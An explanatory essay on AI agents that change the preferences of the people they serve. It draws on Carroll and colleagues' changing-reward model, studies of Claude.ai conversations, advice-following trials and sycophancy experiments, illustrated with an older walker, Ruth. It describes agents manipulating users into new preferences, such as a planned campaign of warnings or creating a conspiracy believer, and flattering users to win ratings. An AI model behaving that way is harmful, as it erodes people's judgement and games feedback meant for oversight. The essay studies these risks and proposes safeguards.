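*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that a person has one fixed reward function. It uses a dynamic reward Markov decision process, a model in which each action the agent takes can change both the world and how the person scores what happens.

In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

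In another example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now rates seeing them at −100, but if he came to believe them, he would rate it at +100. If the agent scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him the theories three times in a row totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An agent that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

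### Three months of warnings

Suppose Ruth's agent warns her about falls every morning from January to March. She keeps walking but enjoys it less, and by April she doesn't want to go any more. She spends her days in the garden and says she is happier. Suppose the two Ruths would score a month as follows, leaving out the falls themselves:

| | Walking | Walking, with daily warnings | Staying at home |
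|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth in January | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ruth in April | −5 | −5 | 11 |

Over two years, the totals depend on whose scores the agent uses:

| Whose scores count | Agent keeps quiet | Agent warns her for three months |
|---|---|---|
| January's Ruth, throughout | 240 | 18 |
| Ruth as she is in each month | 240 | 249 |
| April's Ruth, throughout | −120 | 216 |

The warnings leave Ruth 222 points worse off by her old preferences and 336 points better off by her new ones. Scored month by month, they produce a net gain of 9 points. Over a single year they would produce a net loss of 3 points, and they break even at 15 months, so an agent that plans more than 15 months ahead has a reason to wear her down with warnings.

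Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. An agent that scores each moment by the person's preferences at the time will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and she would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could be without it.

The 9-point lead also depends on comparing the 10 Ruth gives in January with the 11 she gives a month at home in April. If she gave that month a 9 in April, the warnings would never be worthwhile. Nobody can check whether the two scales match, because Ruth never holds both sets of preferences at once.

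### Eight definitions and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned agent should aim for when preferences change. They find a flaw in each.

| Definition | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The ones the person has at each moment | Changing the person can pay |
| Final reward | The ones they end up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the agent has a free hand |
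| Initial reward | The ones they start with | The agent can lock them in, or leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones they would have had without the agent | The agent can't help them improve on those, and may still push them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The ones they have at each moment, if these develop as they would have without the agent | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
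| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays at once, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the agent may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing passes the test |

Judging by Ruth's initial preferences protects her preference for the hill, but it would also give the agent a reason to talk her back up the path if she came to prefer the garden without any prompting. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An agent serving that ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it.

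An agent that looks only one step ahead won't plan slow campaigns like the three months of warnings, but it can still use influence that works immediately. For example, it would always choose clickbait, because it counts the immediate click and ignores the later loss of trust.

The privileged reward covers extrapolated volition, so it inherits the difficulty of deciding who the better-informed Ruth is.

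The last definition is the most useful for Ruth. It lets an agent act only if the result would be at least as good as having no agent by every set of preferences she could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the agent chooses one that it couldn't make better by one set of preferences without making it worse by another. The daily warnings fail, because January's Ruth scores them at 18, against 240 for having no agent. A handrail on the stairs would probably pass, since both Ruths want to stay in the house. But the test would rule out a lot, including a frank conversation that January's Ruth would rather not have.

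Applying the definitions that refer to life without the agent also requires estimating what that life would have been. Ruth's knee might have ended the walks at 75 anyway. After a year of morning messages, even silence would affect her, because she might take it to mean that the danger had passed.

The scores also leave out how the change happened. Suppose the agent had told Ruth about a swimming class instead of warning her, and she had found that she liked the pool better than the hill. The scores could be the same, yet few people would object. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling the Bob example with a different story and the same mathematics. They acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a person's preferences about how their preferences change. Ruth has such preferences and could state them. She might welcome new facts and resent being worn down.

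### What people hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, looking for signs that talking to an AI model undermines people's judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the conversation could leave the person with false beliefs, that the person was handing over moral judgements, and that the person was handing over decisions and actions that ought to reflect their own values. According to Anthropic, severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300, 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000 conversations, respectively. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

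About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. If Ruth had one health conversation a day and the 5% rate applied to her, about 18 of them a year would carry that risk. The true number could be very different, because people vary widely in how often they ask for verdicts.

People mostly invited the AI's influence by asking questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and they usually accepted the answer with little argument. The AI would give a definite verdict on someone's partner, or write a message that the person seemed to send word for word. Some people regretted it, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me".

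Users' ratings were a poor safeguard. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with at least a moderate risk received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average where people appeared to have acted on the AI's judgement or used its words, but above average where they had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it.

A company that trained its models on such ratings might therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. On 360 invented prompts, picking the replies it scored highest did not much change how common undermining replies were.

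The study measures the potential for harm, and the researchers rarely saw what happened after the conversations. They found signs of people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of people acting against their own values in 0.018%, which they regard as minimum estimates. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person over months. Their check on the grading was also loose. Over 95% of grades fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that standard would count "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The researchers found a rise in risky conversations in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but people who rate conversations are an unusual group, so the rise may partly reflect who was rating.

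Ruth could stop using her own judgement even if the agent never overrode her. If she asked "Should I go today?" every morning and did what it said, the agent would not be breaking a rule to follow her choices, because she chose to ask. The agent could instead tell her that the path is wet and that her knee ached last night, then ask what she thinks.

### What happens when people take the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

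People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but the model had only questionnaire answers, whereas Ruth's agent would have years of information about her life.

Their well-being did not improve as a result. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps, or perhaps people who feel ready to change both take advice and feel better.

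Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either would have felt without one. It also doesn't show that the advice changed what anyone wanted, since a person may ask for advice on something they already intend to do. The researchers filtered out harmful replies and tested only one conversation per person, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that advises someone every day for a year.

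*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes a little closer to that situation. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another to the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third to neither. People's views of how competent, useful and close the chatbot was changed mainly with repeated use rather than personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

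But all three groups used a chatbot, so the researchers randomised what it knew, not whether people used one. Answering the same questions five days running might itself have changed some answers. In a pilot, the model escalated the emotional content of conversations, and the researchers rewrote its instructions to stop this. An agent that did the same while discussing falls could frighten Ruth without being told to.

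### Answers that flatter

An agent can also distort Ruth's judgement by agreeing with her. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or other harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

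Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two such experiments in an earlier version of the paper. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a scale of 1 to 7, those who had the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. The flattering model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person. Even so, people rated those replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

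Participants reported what they intended to do, and no one checked whether they apologised. The researchers deliberately chose conflicts with fairly low stakes. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the other model encouraging people to make up.

The agent could easily flatter Ruth when she argues with her daughter about the hill. If she came home angry and the agent told her that her daughter was being controlling, the remark would please her and support her choice to walk. She would probably give the agent a good rating, even though she might lose an evening with her daughter because of what it said. An agent that follows her choices is most at risk of this mistake, because supporting a person's right to decide can turn into telling them that they have decided well.

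Flattery occurs in products as well as experiments. Anderson and colleagues mention that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its models too flattering. Anthropic reports that flattery has declined across its successive models but has not disappeared.

### What being watched does

Ruth's agent affects her even when it says nothing, because she knows that her watch is recording. In six experiments published in 2016, the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin found that people whose walking or reading was measured did more of it but could enjoy it less, because paying attention to their output made it feel like work. They could also become less inclined to continue.

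That would mislead an agent that learns preferences from behaviour. If it showed Ruth her step count every evening, she might walk further but enjoy it less, and the agent would conclude that she valued the hill more than before. The experiments were short, so they don't show how years of measurement would affect a habit as old as hers.

Being monitored doesn't always improve health either. In 2016, John Jakicic and colleagues reported a two-year trial of 471 young adults on a weight-loss programme. Some wore a device that tracked their activity, while the others recorded their own diet and exercise on a website. The device group lost 3.5 kg on average and the others 5.9 kg. Both groups kept records, so the result is about the device rather than recording in general. The participants were also decades younger than Ruth.

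In 2021 Robert Howard and colleagues reported a trial in England with 495 people who had dementia and were living at home. Half were offered a full package of assistive technology, such as sensors and remote alarms, and half a basic one. Over two years, the full package did not keep people in their own homes for longer. The trial mainly tested whether the equipment delayed a move into care, so it leaves open whether people felt safer or more watched. But it weakens the case for accepting more monitoring to keep Ruth at home.

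Monitoring also takes away some of her privacy, and it takes more as agents get better at interpreting what they observe. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches what people do on their computers and infers why they do it. It groups small observations into explanations, then groups those into broader ones. In one illustration, a woman prefers a piece of writing software because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. The researchers tried an agent based on the system with 12 people, observing each for at least four days.

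On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the system's conclusions much deeper than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37). The paper reports no loss of accuracy, though the system's average accuracy rating was lower (1.30 against 1.72). Ruth agreed to let her agent read her watch and her pill dispenser. She may not have realised that it could combine this data with her messages and conclude that she climbs the hill because she is lonely. Even if that were true, she might not want anyone to work it out. If the agent told her, she might start to see her walks that way, even if the agent was wrong.

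Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. A commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, considers AI health coaches that might tell insurers and doctors when people ignore the coaches' recommendations. It discusses Vitality, whose behaviour-change programmes for health and life insurance are meant to improve both customers' well-being and the company's profits. If Ruth thought her insurer could see the hill, she might leave the watch at home on the days when she was most likely to need it.

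### Limits, disclosure and quiet months

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus rejects Sunstein's argument that some steering is unavoidable. He points out that every city has a layout, but urban planning isn't inevitable, because old cities have layouts nobody planned. Similarly, a sunny morning may tempt Ruth up the hill, but nobody designed it to. Koralus also cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. A single well-worded message may therefore have little effect, but the analysis doesn't cover an agent that can try a different wording every morning and keep the ones that work.

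To remove the agent's reason to look for those wordings, its designer should never score it on whether Ruth changes her mind. If fewer hill walks counted as a success, the agent would learn to do whatever reduced them. Removing that incentive is not enough, since each of the eight definitions has a flaw even when no designer wants to steer her. The agent also needs fixed limits on its methods, such as giving one warning for each new fact and never choosing a message because it worked on her before.

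Koralus proposes that AI systems ask questions that help people reason for themselves. "What would make you turn back?" is a better question for Ruth than "Wouldn't the park be safer?" But questions can also steer people, and asking Ruth every day what a broken hip would mean would amount to a daily warning.

Disclosure helps less than people might hope. In the UK trial, three-quarters of participants followed the advice even though the researchers had told them that it came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. The notice may have made some difference, since the trial had no group without it. But a general notice doesn't tell Ruth what the agent has done to her in particular.

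With a dated record, the agent could tell Ruth in April, "I raised falls with you on 90 mornings between January and March. Before that you walked every day and told me you loved it." Ruth might reply that the warnings frightened her, or that they made her face something she had been avoiding. Either way, the agent should follow what she wants now. It shouldn't try to restore her old wish, because that would mean trying to change her mind again. People in the Claude study still approved of conversations that had misled them, so someone Ruth trusts should also be able to read the record, if she agrees.

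The third remedy is a period without advice. For a month, the agent could answer Ruth's questions and call for help if she fell, but not bring anything up itself or show her any figures. If her wish to walk came back, its messages had probably been suppressing it. None of the trials above tested this. The closest comparison is the UK trial, where the difference in mood had disappeared two to three weeks after the single conversation, although many people had acted on the advice in the meantime.

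One month without advice would prove little, because the weather or a visit from Ruth's grandson could explain the change. The agent could instead pair the months and choose at random which month in each pair to give no advice. If its advice made no difference, the chance that Ruth would walk more in the month without advice in every pair would be 1 in 16 with four pairs and 1 in 64 with six, which would take a year.

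This method would miss changes that outlast the advice. A fear the agent caused in March might still keep Ruth indoors during a quiet May, so the two months would look alike and the agent would seem to have had no effect. By the following spring she might also be too unfit to resume her walks. The quiet months should therefore start soon after the agent arrives, while Ruth still walks every day and can say in her own words why she does.
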